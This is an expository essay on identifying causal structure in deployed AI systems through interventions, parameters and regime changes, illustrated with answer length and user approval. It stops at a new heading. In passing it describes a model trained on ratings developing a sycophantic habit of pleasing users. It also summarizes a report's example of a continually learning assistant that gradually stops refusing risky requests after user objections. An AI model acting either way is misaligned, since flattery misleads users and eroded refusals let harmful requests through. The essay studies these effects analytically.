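# Identifying causal structure in deployed AI systems through interventions

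## What does it mean for one thing in an AI system to cause another?

Causal identification means finding out which regularities in a system would persist if someone deliberately changed one of its parts. A deployed AI system is a model in use together with its instructions, serving software, tools and users. It produces many regularities, such as those between the numbers inside the model and its answers, between its instructions and its behavior, and between its answers and what users do next. Anyone who shortens the answers, rewrites the instructions or retrains the model is relying on one of these regularities to persist after the change, and many will not. The tools for identifying the ones that persist come mostly from econometrics, the statistical study of economies, and from the philosophy of causation.

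In a chat assistant's logs, longer answers get a thumbs-up from users more often than shorter ones. Length and approval are therefore correlated, which could happen in at least three ways. Length may raise approval, because a fuller answer covers more of what the user needed. The dependence may also run the other way. Training on user ratings may have left the model with a habit of pleasing users that makes it write more when the conversation shows a user already inclined to approve, in which case that user would have approved of a short answer too. Finally, harder questions may cause both, since they need longer answers and users are grateful to finally get one.

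An operator who wants happier users should do something different in each case. If length makes users happier, the operator should ask the model for longer answers. If the habit of pleasing is the cause, longer answers take longer to read without making users happier, and the operator should look at the training that produced the habit. If difficulty is the cause, the length is fine, and the operator should work on answering hard questions well.

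Published findings on answer length leave the same room for doubt. In *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026) identified 1,718 moments of confusion in 16,851 exchanges between students and an AI tutor. Longer replies were associated with less understanding and more renewed confusion in the student's next message, the opposite of the pattern in the assistant's logs. But a difficult concept would produce the same association if it drew a long reply and still left the student confused, and Sharmin and colleagues call for controlled studies before anyone bases design advice on the result. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), human raters slightly preferred the longer of two answers. GPT-4, acting as the judge in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023), also preferred longer answers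 when comparing one model's answers to the same prompt. The prompt's difficulty cannot explain that preference, but the longer answers may simply have been better, which the paper does not rule out.

### Structural equations and interventions

The philosopher David Lewis described a cause as "something that makes a difference" compared with what would have happened without it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, 2001). Logs record only what did happen. When they mislead, the reason is usually a confounder, a common cause that makes two quantities correlate even if neither affects the other. In the standard example, also used in the Encyclopedia's *Causation and Manipulability*, air pressure moves a barometer's needle and brings the storm, but the needle doesn't affect the weather.

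A structural equation makes such claims exact. It gives a quantity as a function of its direct causes plus a leftover term for the causes the model omits. The right-hand side determines the left, but not the reverse. Here *L* is length, *A* is the user's approval, *D* is difficulty, *u* and *v* are unrelated leftover terms, and the other letters are positive constants.

| Story | Equations | Force length up | Make users readier to approve |
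|---|---|---|---|
| Length raises approval | *L* = *u*; *A* = *aL* + *v* | Approval rises | Length stays |
| The habit of pleasing sets length | *A* = *v*; *L* = *bA* + *u* | Approval stays | Length rises |
| Hard questions produce both | *L* = *cD* + *u*; *A* = *kD* + *v* | Approval stays | Length stays |

All three rows give a positive correlation between *L* and *A*, but they differ in what happens when someone intervenes. Setting length to a chosen value means replacing the equation for *L* with that value and leaving every other equation unchanged.

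Measuring the confounder is not always enough to identify a causal effect. Suppose that difficulty and length both affect approval, with *L* = *cD* + *u* and *A* = *kD* + *aL* + *v*. Substituting the first equation into the second removes length and gives *A* = (*k* + *ac*)*D* + (*au* + *v*). The two versions are observationally equivalent, meaning that they imply the same correlations among difficulty, length and approval. Yet an extra unit of length adds *a* to approval in the original version and nothing in the rewritten one. The leftover terms in the rewritten version, *u* and *au* + *v*, both contain *u*. An analyst with good grounds for ruling out such overlap could therefore still choose between the versions, but logs rarely provide those grounds. For this reason, Heckman and Pinto (2022), in *Causality and Econometrics*, separate the question of what effect one quantity has on another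 from the question of identifiability, which is whether the available data and assumptions determine a single answer.

What counts as reaching in from outside? The philosopher James Woodward gave four conditions in 2003, which *What is macroeconomic causality?* restates. Let the operator toss a coin for each request and, on heads, set the answer to some target length. The coin is a proper intervention variable for length, with respect to approval, if:

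1. The coin has an effect on length.
2. For some results of the toss, the coin alone determines length, and difficulty and habit no longer influence it.
3. Any effect of the coin on approval passes through length. An instruction to write more that also makes the tone warmer breaks this condition, much as a sugar pill breaks it in medicine when the patient recovers from the attention.
4. The coin is statistically independent of every cause of approval that acts by a route around length. An operator who asks for long answers only when the question is hard breaks this one.

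Condition 2 is the strictest, and *What is macroeconomic causality?* argues that economists can define an intervention on the cause without it. It can also be dropped for language models, since an instruction usually shifts the length of an answer without fixing it. The remaining conditions define an intervention as a change to one quantity from outside, which affects the outcome only through that quantity and is unrelated to the outcome's other causes.

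*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses a coin flip of this kind that was already running on compar:IA, a public site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbot answers to the same prompt and vote. The French Ministry of Culture runs the site. From March 2026, whenever a model had answered the same opening prompt before, the site drew a random number to decide whether the model would write a fresh answer on screen or the site would display the stored one all at once. The draw determines how the answer arrives and is unrelated to the question's difficulty. Condition 3 is the hardest to meet here, because a fresh answer also differs from the stored one in its wording. The paper therefore also compares different showings of the same text, for 265 texts. The identical text won 57% of its decisive votes when it unfolded on screen and 29% when it appeared at once. This second comparison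 is not fully randomized, because a text's fresh showing always comes before its replays. Still, within the same prompt, a replay cut the chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, so the two comparisons agree despite having different weaknesses.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation in which p(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among cases where X equals x, and p(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when an intervention sets X to x. A storm is more likely when the barometer reading is low, so p(storm | low reading) is above p(storm). Pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the chance of a storm, so p(storm | do(low reading)) equals p(storm). For the assistant, p(approval | long answer) is high in all three stories, but p(approval | do(long answer)) exceeds p(approval) only if length itself raises approval. The operator therefore can't distinguish the habit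 of pleasing from the difficulty of the questions by experimenting on length. The operator would have to shift approval by some other means, perhaps a price cut, and see whether length changes too.

The do-expression also needs a definite value of x. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) cites an experiment that varied the length of AI explanations. When the AI's reasoning was wrong, people caught the error more often with medium-length explanations than with shorter or longer ones, so lengthening an explanation could make them more or less likely to catch the error, depending on the lengths compared.

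Work on reward models, which score answers as a stand-in for human preference, shows most clearly how far the two probabilities can diverge. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plots one reward model's scores for 4,000 answers against their length, which reflects p(y | x), and treats the strong correlation it finds as a bias towards length. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) sought to estimate p(y | do(x)) by having GPT-4o rewrite answers to change only one attribute, such as length. The rewriter also fixed typos, which breaches condition 3, so they had it rewrite each new answer to restore the original attribute, then compared the two rewrites, since both had been tidied. The apparent effect of length shrank a good deal, and they suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive comparison. Their correction assumes that the rewriter's side effects are alike in both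 directions and simply add to the score. That is easier to believe of typo fixes than of the material a rewriter must invent to make a short answer long.

### Three levels of causal question

A language model is a network that takes a text and computes probabilities for the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its weights are the numbers, up to hundreds of billions, that are set during training and determine how it computes. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes anew for each text. In sampling, the serving software draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats, so the same question can get answers of different lengths. A system prompt is text that the operator places before every conversation, such as "be concise".

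Most outsiders reach the strongest models through an API, an interface that lets a program send text and get text back. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, calls this black-box access. Grey-box access adds information such as output probabilities. White-box access, which open weights allow, lets a researcher inspect the whole computation.

Causal questions about answer length arise at three levels, each requiring a different kind of access. Inside the network, one can ask which activations make an answer long, or make a reward model favour a long one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) works at this level, looking for a direction (a weighted combination of activations) that separates long correct answers from concise correct answers to the same question. It also finds that training reward models not to prefer length can go too far, so that they favour concise wrong answers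 over right ones.

Some causal questions concern how the served model's input affects its output, such as whether adding "be concise" to the system prompt shortens answers. Anyone with API access can test this. Others concern how the service affects its users' behavior, such as their votes on compar:IA. A clean intervention there requires control of the service or random assignment already running in it. An answer at one level does not carry over to the next, since a system prompt may halve the length of answers without changing how much users approve of them.

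White-box access might seem to end the matter, since every step of the computation is open to view. For single activations it very nearly does: a researcher can change any one of them, rerun the network and see exactly what follows. But the stories about the assistant concern difficulty and a habit of pleasing, and no component of the network carries those names. Somebody has to propose which activations stand for difficulty, and more than one proposal can fit. (Dobriban notes, more modestly, that the internals of such complicated networks are hard to use at all.)

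Suppose a researcher raises an activation *h* and the model's answers grow longer. In the logs, *h* is high whenever the question is hard, but it is also high whenever the user writes a long, courteous message, because the people with hard questions happen to be the ones who write that way. The researcher can't yet tell whether difficulty or the user's manner lengthens the answer. The arithmetic from *h* to the output is the same in both cases, and raising *h* again would just raise whatever it represents. Activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the network into another, has the same limitation. The researcher needs inputs that separate difficulty from manner, such as a curt message with a hard question in it, and may then find that *h* tracks some blend that has no name. Similarly, a macroeconomist with a record of every purchase in a country would still have to decide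 what "the price level" is before asking whether the money supply affects it.

For ninety years, econometricians have worked on systems that they could observe in detail but seldom manipulate. According to Heckman and Pinto, the original purpose was to plan policy for the years after the Second World War using models fitted to data from the Depression. Three ideas from this work apply to AI systems. First, a causal relationship is invariant, meaning that it stays the same under a stated class of interventions on the cause. Second, the economists Herbert Simon and Kevin Hoover work out causal order by distinguishing parameters, which someone outside the system can set independently of one another, from variables, whose values the system determines. Third, a regime change, such as a new system prompt or new weights, can be evidence of which way causation runs, because the direction affects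 which relationships survive the change.

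## What counts as a parameter and what as a variable in an AI system?

An equation alone does not show which of its variables are causes and which are effects. For example, the ideal gas law, *PV* = *kT*, only relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature (*k* is constant for a given amount of gas). Herbert Simon's 1953 paper on causal order derives a direction from the other equations that hold alongside such a law. Weinberger, in *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations*, explains the method with a gas in a rigid container that sits in a bath of constant temperature. The container adds the equation *V* = *c*₁ and the bath adds *T* = *c*₂. One can now solve for volume and temperature without knowing the pressure, but solving for the pressure requires both, so they come before it in the causal order.

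If a freely sliding piston replaces the rigid lid, the weight on the piston sets the pressure, and one solves for volume last. The gas law is the same in both set-ups, but the quantities that have an equation to themselves differ. Weinberger points out that knowing which quantities these are is already causal knowledge, because someone has to know that the bath sets the gas's temperature. The method also needs equations that omit some of the quantities. If every quantity appeared in every equation, one would have to solve for them all together, and none would come first. Fennell (2005), in *A Philosophical Analysis of Causality in Econometrics*, finds a similar requirement behind the econometricians' conditions for identifying a coefficient. Those conditions hold only if the causal structure is sparse enough for an experiment on it to be possible, at least hypothetically.

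For the chat assistant, with letters assigned afresh, two equations are enough:

*L* = *b* + *v*

*A* = *aL* + *e*

Here *L* is the length of an answer in hundreds of words, *b* is the target length set by the operator's instructions, and *v* is the variation around that target between answers. *A* is the user's approval, *a* is the extra approval from another hundred words, and *e* is everything else that affects approval. We assume that *v* and *e* are unrelated, each with a mean of zero and a variance of one. We can solve for *L* without knowing *A*, but we need *L* to solve for *A*, so length precedes approval by Simon's method.

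### The same data with the order reversed

A colleague who believes that approval comes first can write the same system differently:

*A* = *c* + *w*

*L* = *d* + *gA* + *z*

To make this fit, the colleague sets *c* = *ab*, *g* = *a*/(*a*² + 1) and *d* = *b*(1 − *ag*). The leftover terms become *w* = *av* + *e* and *z* = (1 − *ag*)*v* − *ge*. Substituting these expressions gives back the original equations exactly, so the two versions are observationally equivalent. The leftover terms don't distinguish the versions either, because *w* and *z* are uncorrelated, just as *v* and *e* are, even though both depend on *v* and *e*. Yet when Simon's method is applied to the colleague's equations, it puts approval before length.

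The two versions come apart when somebody changes something. The table follows the coefficients through two changes.

| Event | Original version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | *a* = 1, *b* = 2 | *c* = 2, *d* = 1, *g* = 0.5 |
| The operator asks for longer answers | *a* = 1, *b* = 3 | *c* = 3, *d* = 1.5, *g* = 0.5 |
| Starting again, users come to value length more | *a* = 2, *b* = 2 | *c* = 4, *d* = 0.4, *g* = 0.4 |

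Each event changes one number in the original version. In the rewritten version, the operator's request changes *c* and *d* together, and as long as *a* stays at 1, *c* must remain exactly twice *d*. The shift in users' taste changes all three coefficients and the variances of *w* and *z*. This happens because the original has four adjustable numbers (*a*, *b* and two variances) and the rewritten version has five (*c*, *d*, *g* and two variances), so any four of the five restrict the last one.

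The algebra shows this only because the original approval equation has no constant term. With a constant added, both versions have five numbers, and every combination of *c*, *d*, *g* and the variances corresponds to some combination in the original, so the algebra constrains neither set. The original version is still preferable because the service's operator has a text box that changes *b* without changing the other original coefficients, whereas nobody has a control that changes *c* without changing *d*.

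Kevin Hoover's account of causality rests on facts of this kind. *Causal Structure and Hierarchies of Model* (Hoover 2011) describes it as a structural account grounded in Simon's 1953 paper, and Tobias Henschen's *What is macroeconomic causality?* reconstructs the details. On this account, one controls variables indirectly, by controlling parameters directly. A set of parameters is privileged if the equations keep their form when someone changes those parameters. This requires the parameters to be variation-free, meaning that the value of one doesn't limit the values of the others. Causal order is the order that Simon's method yields when the equations use the privileged parameters. Choosing between the parameter sets *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, *g* is therefore a causal claim, even though both sets describe the same data.

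Hoover also offers a test that compares sets of parameters. In the original version, length depends on *b*, and approval depends on both *a* and *b*. The parameters of length are a proper subset of the parameters of approval, so length is the cause. But the test can miss cases, such as one Henschen takes from Hoover's own work, in which one quantity equals a parameter *p* and a second equals *p* times the first. Both quantities have *p* as their only parameter, so neither set is a proper subset of the other, although the first quantity clearly comes before the second in the causal order. Henschen therefore prefers the definition that relies only on privileged parameters and Simon's ordering.

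Being variation-free is weaker than being statistically independent. An operator may raise the temperature, which makes token sampling more random, every time she loosens the instructions. The two settings are still variation-free because she could change either one alone, but she cannot separate their effects using her logs. LeRoy (2024) makes the same distinction in *Reconsidering Causation* and adds that most of the difficulty in applied work is deciding which quantities are external and independent of one another.

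Defining causation through parameters that someone can "control" or "set" is circular, because controlling or setting a parameter means causing it to take a value. Henschen finds the same circle in every definition he examines, including the one he defends. A theory meant to explain causation in terms of something else would fail because of this circle. Hoover isn't offering such a theory, and he considers the circle less troubling for finding causes than for saying what causation is. It matters even less for deployed AI, because an operator knows from the service's settings page that she can edit the system prompt and doesn't have to infer this from correlations.

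### One conversation, one service, one series of releases

Whether a quantity is a parameter or a variable depends on how much of the world the description covers. During a conversation, nothing the user types changes the system prompt, and the prompt governs every answer, so it is a parameter in a description of that conversation. But the operator rewrites the prompt when she is unhappy with the complaints, ratings or bill. In a description of the service over several weeks that includes the operator, the prompt is therefore a variable.

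Other settings behave similarly. Tool permissions determine which outside programs the model may call, such as a web search or a code runner. Routing rules determine which of several models answers a request. The weights stay the same through the conversation and the operator's revisions, until the developer trains a new release.

| Quantity | Within one conversation | In the service over weeks | Across releases over months |
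|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, sampled tokens, length of an answer | Variable | Variable | Variable |
| User's messages | Opening message: parameter; later ones: variable | Variable | Variable |
| Temperature | Parameter | Variable if the operator tunes it to results | Variable |
| System prompt | Parameter | Variable | Variable |
| Tool permissions | Parameter, unless the user can grant them midway | Variable | Variable |
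| Routing rule | Parameter | Variable | Variable |
| Choice of model for a given request | Variable if the rule responds to the request | Variable | Variable |
| Weights | Parameter | Parameter | Variable |
| Training procedure | Parameter, acting only through the weights | Parameter, acting only through the weights | Parameter, if the developer keeps it fixed |

The entries describe typical practice, and a deliberate act can change them. If the operator tosses a coin to choose between two system prompts for each conversation, complaints and ratings no longer affect the choice, so the prompt is a parameter again.

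Routing needs two rows, one for the rule and one for its results. Suppose a service sends requests to a smaller model whenever its servers are busy. The rule responds to changes in server load, and its response changes the load in turn. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, observes that typical feedback mechanisms do not hold the quantity they control constant, although people often describe them that way. An engineer can change the balance between speed and quality by changing the threshold at which the rule switches models. Forcing the load to a chosen value would stop the rule from controlling it.

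A researcher with white-box access can overwrite any single weight and leave the rest alone, so each weight passes Hoover's test. Developers rarely work this way. They choose data, an objective and a number of training steps, and millions of weights change together. At their level, the independently settable quantities belong to the training procedure and may not include the traits they care about. In *One Bias After Another*, for example, training some reward models against length changed both their preference for short answers and their preference for correct ones, and they ended up favoring concise wrong answers.

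### Time scales, and models that keep learning

Moving from a conversation to a series of releases lengthens the period under study, and Weinberger shows that this alone can change a causal order. His example is a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. Over a few seconds, more inflow raises the water, deeper water raises the pressure at the bottom, and higher pressure pushes more water out. Once the tub has settled, the outflow equals the inflow, so the inflow alone determines the outflow, and depth comes last in the causal order. Tipping a bucket of water into the tub speeds up the outflow for a while but doesn't change its settled value.

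He connects such descriptions using two operations from work by Yumi Iwasaki and Simon. Equilibration moves to a longer time scale, over which a quantity has had time to settle. Exogenization moves to a shorter one, over which slow influences are too small to matter, so the slow quantity can be treated as given from outside. For example, over several years rainfall affects the wheat harvest, but the harvest has no noticeable effect on rainfall. Over a century, agriculture affects the climate, so treating rainfall as external is only an approximation, though a good one for the farmer.

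In any one conversation, the model's weights affect its answer, and the answer affects the user's rating. If the developer trains the next release on those ratings, they also affect the weights months later. Researchers can ignore this feedback when they study a single conversation, but not when they compare this year's ratings with last year's.

The separation between parameters and variables depends on how companies run their models today. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which developers train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it, and the deployed model learns nothing from its users until a separate update. This holds even for an assistant that remembers a user's name, because the software looks up the name and adds it to the input. Past conversations then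 affect later inputs but leave the weights unchanged. The Initiative adds that companies disclose little about how often they update their models, so an outside user who assumes the weights stay constant for a month is often taking that on trust.

Now suppose that a model does keep learning from its users. In the two-equation example, let the service adjust *b* after each conversation by the rule *b*(next) = *b* + *rA*(*L* − *b*), where *r* is a small positive number. If an unusually long answer earns approval, the model aims for longer answers from then on. On average, *b* moves by *r* times *a* per conversation. The operator chose the starting value *b*₀ freely, but within weeks *b* reflects *a*, the users' taste for length, so the two are no longer variation-free. The parameters are now *b*₀, *r* and *a*, and from the second conversation on, all three affect both length and approval.

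Hoover's subset test can no longer show whether length causes approval or the reverse, because the two now have the same set of parameters. Dating the variables restores the order, since today's length affects today's approval, which affects tomorrow's length. An analyst who pools a year of logs without dates gets a correlation that mixes both directions, and an operator who asks whether length causes approval has to specify the period.

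The Initiative gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant that refuses risky requests. Some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are. If the model learns from what satisfies users, it may learn that giving way after an objection usually goes well, and refuse less and less, without anyone attacking it. A frozen model might also give way to objections, but it would do so just as often a month later. In the learning model, each objection affects its own conversation and, slightly, all later ones, so a test of a single conversation would miss the later effects. Among other remedies, the Initiative suggests that developers keep detailed logs of what a model learned in use. Such logs would also help causal analysis, since analysts could treat each period between recorded updates as a separate regime. In January 2026 the Initiative wrote that this kind of learning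 had not yet reached frontier models at scale.

### Must an intervention change a parameter?

For Hoover, to intervene is to change a parameter. Henschen objects that this leaves out ordinary monetary policy. The Federal Reserve changes the real interest rate by supplying reserves to banks or removing them, so it intervenes on a variable without changing any parameter of the standard model. The same can happen in a chat service. Suppose a human reviewer deletes a rambling paragraph from one answer before the user sees it. This changes *L* but not *a* or *b*, because the instructions still aim for the same length and the users' taste is the same.

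One can defend Hoover by adding a term to the equation, *L* = *b* + *v* + *h*, where *h* is zero unless a reviewer edits the answer. LeRoy argues that an analyst can always do this, because a model can accommodate any conceivable intervention by including an external "shift variable" for it. Restricting interventions to parameters then requires little more than adding such variables to the model. Henschen proposes allowing interventions on both parameters and variables. In Hoover's model of money and prices, people form their expectations from the growth rate of money, and Henschen accepts that a central bank may act by changing that rate. An operator who edits the system prompt similarly changes a standing rule rather than a single answer. Henschen conjectures, without offering a proof, that if both kinds of intervention are allowed, Hoover's account coincides with a modified version of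 Woodward's.

His other, more serious complaint is that Hoover denies that a change of parameter must meet the conditions that rule out other routes to the outcome (numbers 3 and 4 in the earlier list). Take the earlier instruction that lengthens answers but also warms the tone, and suppose that users respond only to the tone. The operator controls the instruction directly, and when she adds it, length and approval both rise, although length has no effect on approval. Hoover's definition can accommodate this case. In the correct equations, the instruction appears in the equation for approval and length does not, so one can solve for either length or approval without the other, and neither precedes the other. But an operator running the experiment doesn't have the correct equations, because she is still trying to find them. A change of parameter must therefore meet Henschen's conditions if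 it is to serve as evidence.

### Does it matter how the change is made?

Stephen LeRoy doubts that "the effect of length on approval" always names anything. In *Implementation-Neutral Causation* (2015), LeRoy calls causation implementation neutral when every way of producing a given change in the cause has the same effect on the outcome. Where this fails, the question has no single answer. His later paper gives the general form for two external variables, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and constant coefficients:

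*y*₁ = *β*₁₁*x*₁ + *β*₁₂*x*₂

*y*₂ = *α*₂₁*y*₁ + *β*₂₂*x*₂

Raising *y*₁ by one unit through *x*₁ changes *y*₂ by *α*₂₁. Raising *y*₁ by the same amount through *x*₂ changes *y*₂ by *α*₂₁ + *β*₂₂/*β*₁₂, because *x*₂ also affects *y*₂ directly.

Let *y*₁ be the length of answers in words and *y*₂ be approval in points. An operator can shorten answers by asking for concision in the system prompt, *x*₁, or by tightening a token cap, *x*₂, a limit at which the software stops the model even in mid-sentence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra word lowers approval by 0.01 points. Each notch on the cap removes 50 words, but it also lowers approval by 1.5 points because users dislike answers that break off. Shortening answers by 100 words through the prompt then raises approval by 1 point. Shortening them by the same amount through the cap takes two notches, which add 1 point for the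 shorter length and subtract 3 for the broken-off answers, so approval falls by 2.

Retraining is harder to fit in. New weights may shorten answers by cutting padding or by cutting substance, and they may also change tone and accuracy, so the operator can't even list the ways retraining affects approval other than through length. LeRoy argues that if the analyst has treated a coefficient as a constant, changing it means comparing two models, which doesn't identify causes within either. He compares it to asking a mathematician what would happen if π had another value. She may instead declare the coefficient an external variable, but then the model is no longer linear, and she has to say so from the start. She can still compare approval before and after the new release, but that measures the effect of the whole release, and shorter answers are only part of it.

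He also rejects replacing the equation for length to compute p(approval | do(length)). The replacement is harmless when causation is implementation neutral. Otherwise it removes the link between the cap and approval, and so changes the model being studied. LeRoy (2018), in *Implementation Neutrality and Treatment Evaluation*, makes the same objection to formal methods for evaluating treatments that leave out how the treatments come about.

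Followers of Woodward can reply that tightening the cap was never an intervention on length, because the cap affects approval by a route that bypasses length, which breaks condition 3. On their view, the effect of length is the 0.01 points per word found using the prompt, and tightening the cap is a poor way to measure it. LeRoy allows something close to this, which he calls conditional causation, where *α*₂₁ is the effect of *y*₁ on *y*₂ with *x*₂ held constant. In his example, a family is choosing between an expensive private university and a cheaper public one. The family's income affects both the choice and the student's later earnings, but since the family knows its income, it wants to know the effect of the choice at that income. Similarly, an operator who will never change the cap wants to know the effect of length at the cap's current setting.

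The remaining disagreement is about which question the operator should ask. Woodward's conditions isolate the effect of length, but every actual method of shortening an answer also changes something else, at the least which sentences remain. An experiment that randomizes a request for concision measures the effect of that request. The operator can't assume a token cap would have the same effect, because users in the example are bothered by answers that break off.

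## How does a change of regime reveal the direction of causation?

A regime is a period in which a system's parameters stay the same. Logs from a single regime can't show whether the operator or her colleague is right about length and approval, but data from before and after a change can, if the two of them know enough about what changed.

Hoover (1991), in *The causal direction between money and prices*, built a test on this idea. He writes *M* for the amount of money in an economy, *P* for the level of prices, and D(*M*, *P*) for their joint probability distribution. The conditional distribution D(*P* | *M*) gives the probabilities of different price levels at each amount of money, and the marginal distribution D(*M*) describes money without reference to prices. By the definition of conditional probability,

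D(*M*, *P*) = D(*P* | *M*) D(*M*) = D(*M* | *P*) D(*P*).

The first product matches the view that money causes prices, since it starts with an amount of money and then gives the prices that go with it. The second matches the view that prices cause money. Both equal the same joint distribution, so observations from a single regime can't distinguish the two views.

The same problem arises when researchers evaluate AI models on data like their training data. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures, each showing three colored digits made from MNIST's handwritten digits. Each digit's hue tracked its size, so a network could find the right answer from either shape or color. The networks made no errors on new pictures like these. But when the researchers edited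 a single digit, the networks disagreed with the shape-based labels 26% of the time, as often as the hue-based labels did. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that more data from the same regime cannot resolve the ambiguity if the combinations that would resolve it never occur there.

### What each kind of change leaves alone

Suppose money causes prices and the central bank changes how it supplies money. Then D(*M*) changes, and so does D(*P*), because prices depend on money. But prices still respond to any given amount of money as they did before, so D(*P* | *M*) stays the same. If the government imposes price controls instead, D(*P* | *M*) and D(*P*) change, while D(*M*) stays the same because prices don't affect money. D(*M* | *P*) changes in both cases, since it depends on the parameters of both processes. If prices cause money, the same reasoning applies with *M* and *P* swapped.

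| Distribution | Money causes prices; money process changes | Money causes prices; price process changes | Prices cause money; money process changes | Prices cause money; price process changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *P* given *M* | Stable | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| *M* | Changes | Stable | Changes | Changes |
| *M* given *P* | Changes | Changes | Changes | Stable |
| *P* | Changes | Changes | Stable | Changes |

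An analyst who knows that only the money process changed can check whether D(*P* | *M*) or D(*P*) stayed stable. Money causes prices if D(*P* | *M*) was stable, and prices cause money if D(*P*) was.

The operator's model, *L* = *b* + *v* and *A* = *aL* + *e*, has the same form as Hoover's example, with length in place of money and approval in place of prices. Let *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 4, and let *v* and *e* each have a variance of 1. The slope of approval on length is *a* = 0.5. The slope of length on approval is *a* var(*v*) / (*a*² var(*v*) + var(*e*)) = 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. The next table shows all four distributions under three separate changes, each made from the same starting point.

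| Distribution | Start | Variance of length rises to 4 | Target length *b* rises to 6 | Taste for length *a* falls to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *L*: mean, variance | 4, 1 | 4, 4 | 6, 1 | 4, 1 |
| *A* given *L*: slope, variance | 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 1 | 0.25, 1 |
| *A*: mean, variance | 2, 1.25 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.25 | 1, 1.06 |
| *L* given *A*: intercept, slope, variance | 3.2, 0.4, 0.8 | 2, 1.0, 2 | 4.8, 0.4, 0.8 | 3.76, 0.24, 0.94 |

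The operator could raise the variance of length by randomly asking for brief answers in some conversations and full ones in others. The slope of approval on length then stays at 0.5, while the slope of length on approval rises from 0.4 to 1.0. If approval causes length, as the colleague holds, changing how the service sets length should not affect the distribution of approval, but the variance of approval rises from 1.25 to 2.

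If users come to care less about length, the distribution of length stays the same, but the slopes of approval on length and of length on approval both change. The slope of length on approval falls to about 0.24, although the colleague would expect the distribution of length given approval to stay the same when only users change. When the operator raises the target length, both slopes stay the same and only the intercept of length on approval changes, so an analyst has to compare whole distributions and not just slopes.

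### Money and prices in the United States

Milton Friedman and other monetarists held that changes in the money supply cause changes in prices. Some later economists argued that bank deposits, a large part of the money supply, respond passively to economic activity. Hoover asked whether the Federal Reserve, if it can control the money supply, can use it to control prices. He set aside the usual Granger causality tests because they show whether past values of one series help to forecast another, not whether controlling one would control the other.

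He first compiled a history of events that might have altered either process. Those between 1950 and 1953 included credit controls, Korean War wage and price controls, and a 1951 accord between the Federal Reserve and the Treasury that led to the end of support for government bond prices. Those after mid-1966 included a credit crunch, President Nixon's wage and price controls, two oil shocks, interest-bearing checking accounts and, from 1979 to 1982, a new way of controlling bank reserves. He found nothing comparable between the start of 1954 and mid-1966, so he used those 50 quarters as a baseline.

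He fitted four regressions for prices on the baseline data: one with both money and interest rates among the predictors, one with only money, one with only interest rates and one with neither. He fitted four matching regressions for money, with prices replacing money as a predictor. The price regressions measured money as currency plus checking deposits, while the money regressions explained only deposits because the Federal Reserve controls currency directly. He then extended each regression one quarter at a time, back to 1950 and forward to 1985, and ran Chow tests at each step to check whether coefficients estimated on one stretch of data also fit another.

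Going backward in time, all four price regressions broke down in 1951 and 1952, as the Korean War controls began and ended, which indicates that the price process changed. Three of the money regressions broke down too, but the one that included prices and left out interest rates was stable apart from one borderline result. It became unstable when Hoover also removed prices. According to his table, prices cause money if a change in the price process leaves *M* given *P* stable but not *M* alone. Leaving out interest rates probably helped because the credit controls had disturbed them.

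Going forward in time, all four price regressions broke down around 1973–75 and again around 1979–84. Hoover attributes these breaks mainly to jumps in the prices of oil and other commodities, since the timing doesn't quite fit Nixon's controls. But the two price regressions that included money had already failed, in 1967 and 1970, while the two without money lasted until 1973. All four money regressions had broken down by late 1967, which suggests that the money process changed after the credit crunch. Only the price regressions without money stayed stable through that change, as one would expect if money does not cause prices.

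Hoover concluded that, on balance, prices cause money rather than the reverse. He also checked whether prices predicted deposits only because the Federal Reserve was reacting to inflation. If so, the Federal Reserve's instruments, such as bank reserves and the discount rate, should have predicted deposits better than prices did. Adding these instruments to the regressions made no significant difference.

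The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The backward comparison covers only 16 quarters, and a test that finds no break in so short a period may lack the power to detect one. Hoover decided whether a regression had broken down by weighing several tests and many plots against the historical record, without a mechanical rule. He calls one piece of the later evidence on money "a weak reed". He also allows that money may affect prices indirectly. His price regressions include wages, for instance, so they would miss an effect of money that worked entirely through wages.

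### Super exogeneity

Hoover notes that his idea of stability is close to super exogeneity, which the econometricians Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard defined in 1983. Super exogeneity requires weak exogeneity. Length is weakly exogenous for *a* if an analyst can estimate *a* efficiently from the distribution of approval given length, without knowing how length is distributed. Super exogeneity also requires the parameters of the conditional distribution to stay the same under a stated class of interventions. In the length example, both requirements hold for *a* when the operator changes the target length or its variance.

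Weak exogeneity doesn't depend on the direction of causation. If the approval equation has a constant, approval is weakly exogenous for the slope of length on approval, and the colleague can estimate that slope of 0.4 as efficiently as the operator can estimate 0.5. But the colleague's slope rises to 1.0 when the operator raises the variance of length, so approval fails the second part.

Engle, Hendry and Richard wanted to know when a conditional model stays the same after a change of policy, so that an analyst can keep using it. Hoover uses the same property to study the direction of causation. He checks which conditional distribution has it and which lacks it, and treats both results as evidence.

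Even if money causes prices, D(*P* | *M*), the distribution of prices given money, may change under a new monetary policy if people form expectations about the policy and act on them. The only remaining evidence of direction is then that D(*M*), the distribution of money, stays the same when the price process changes.

### Invariant causal prediction

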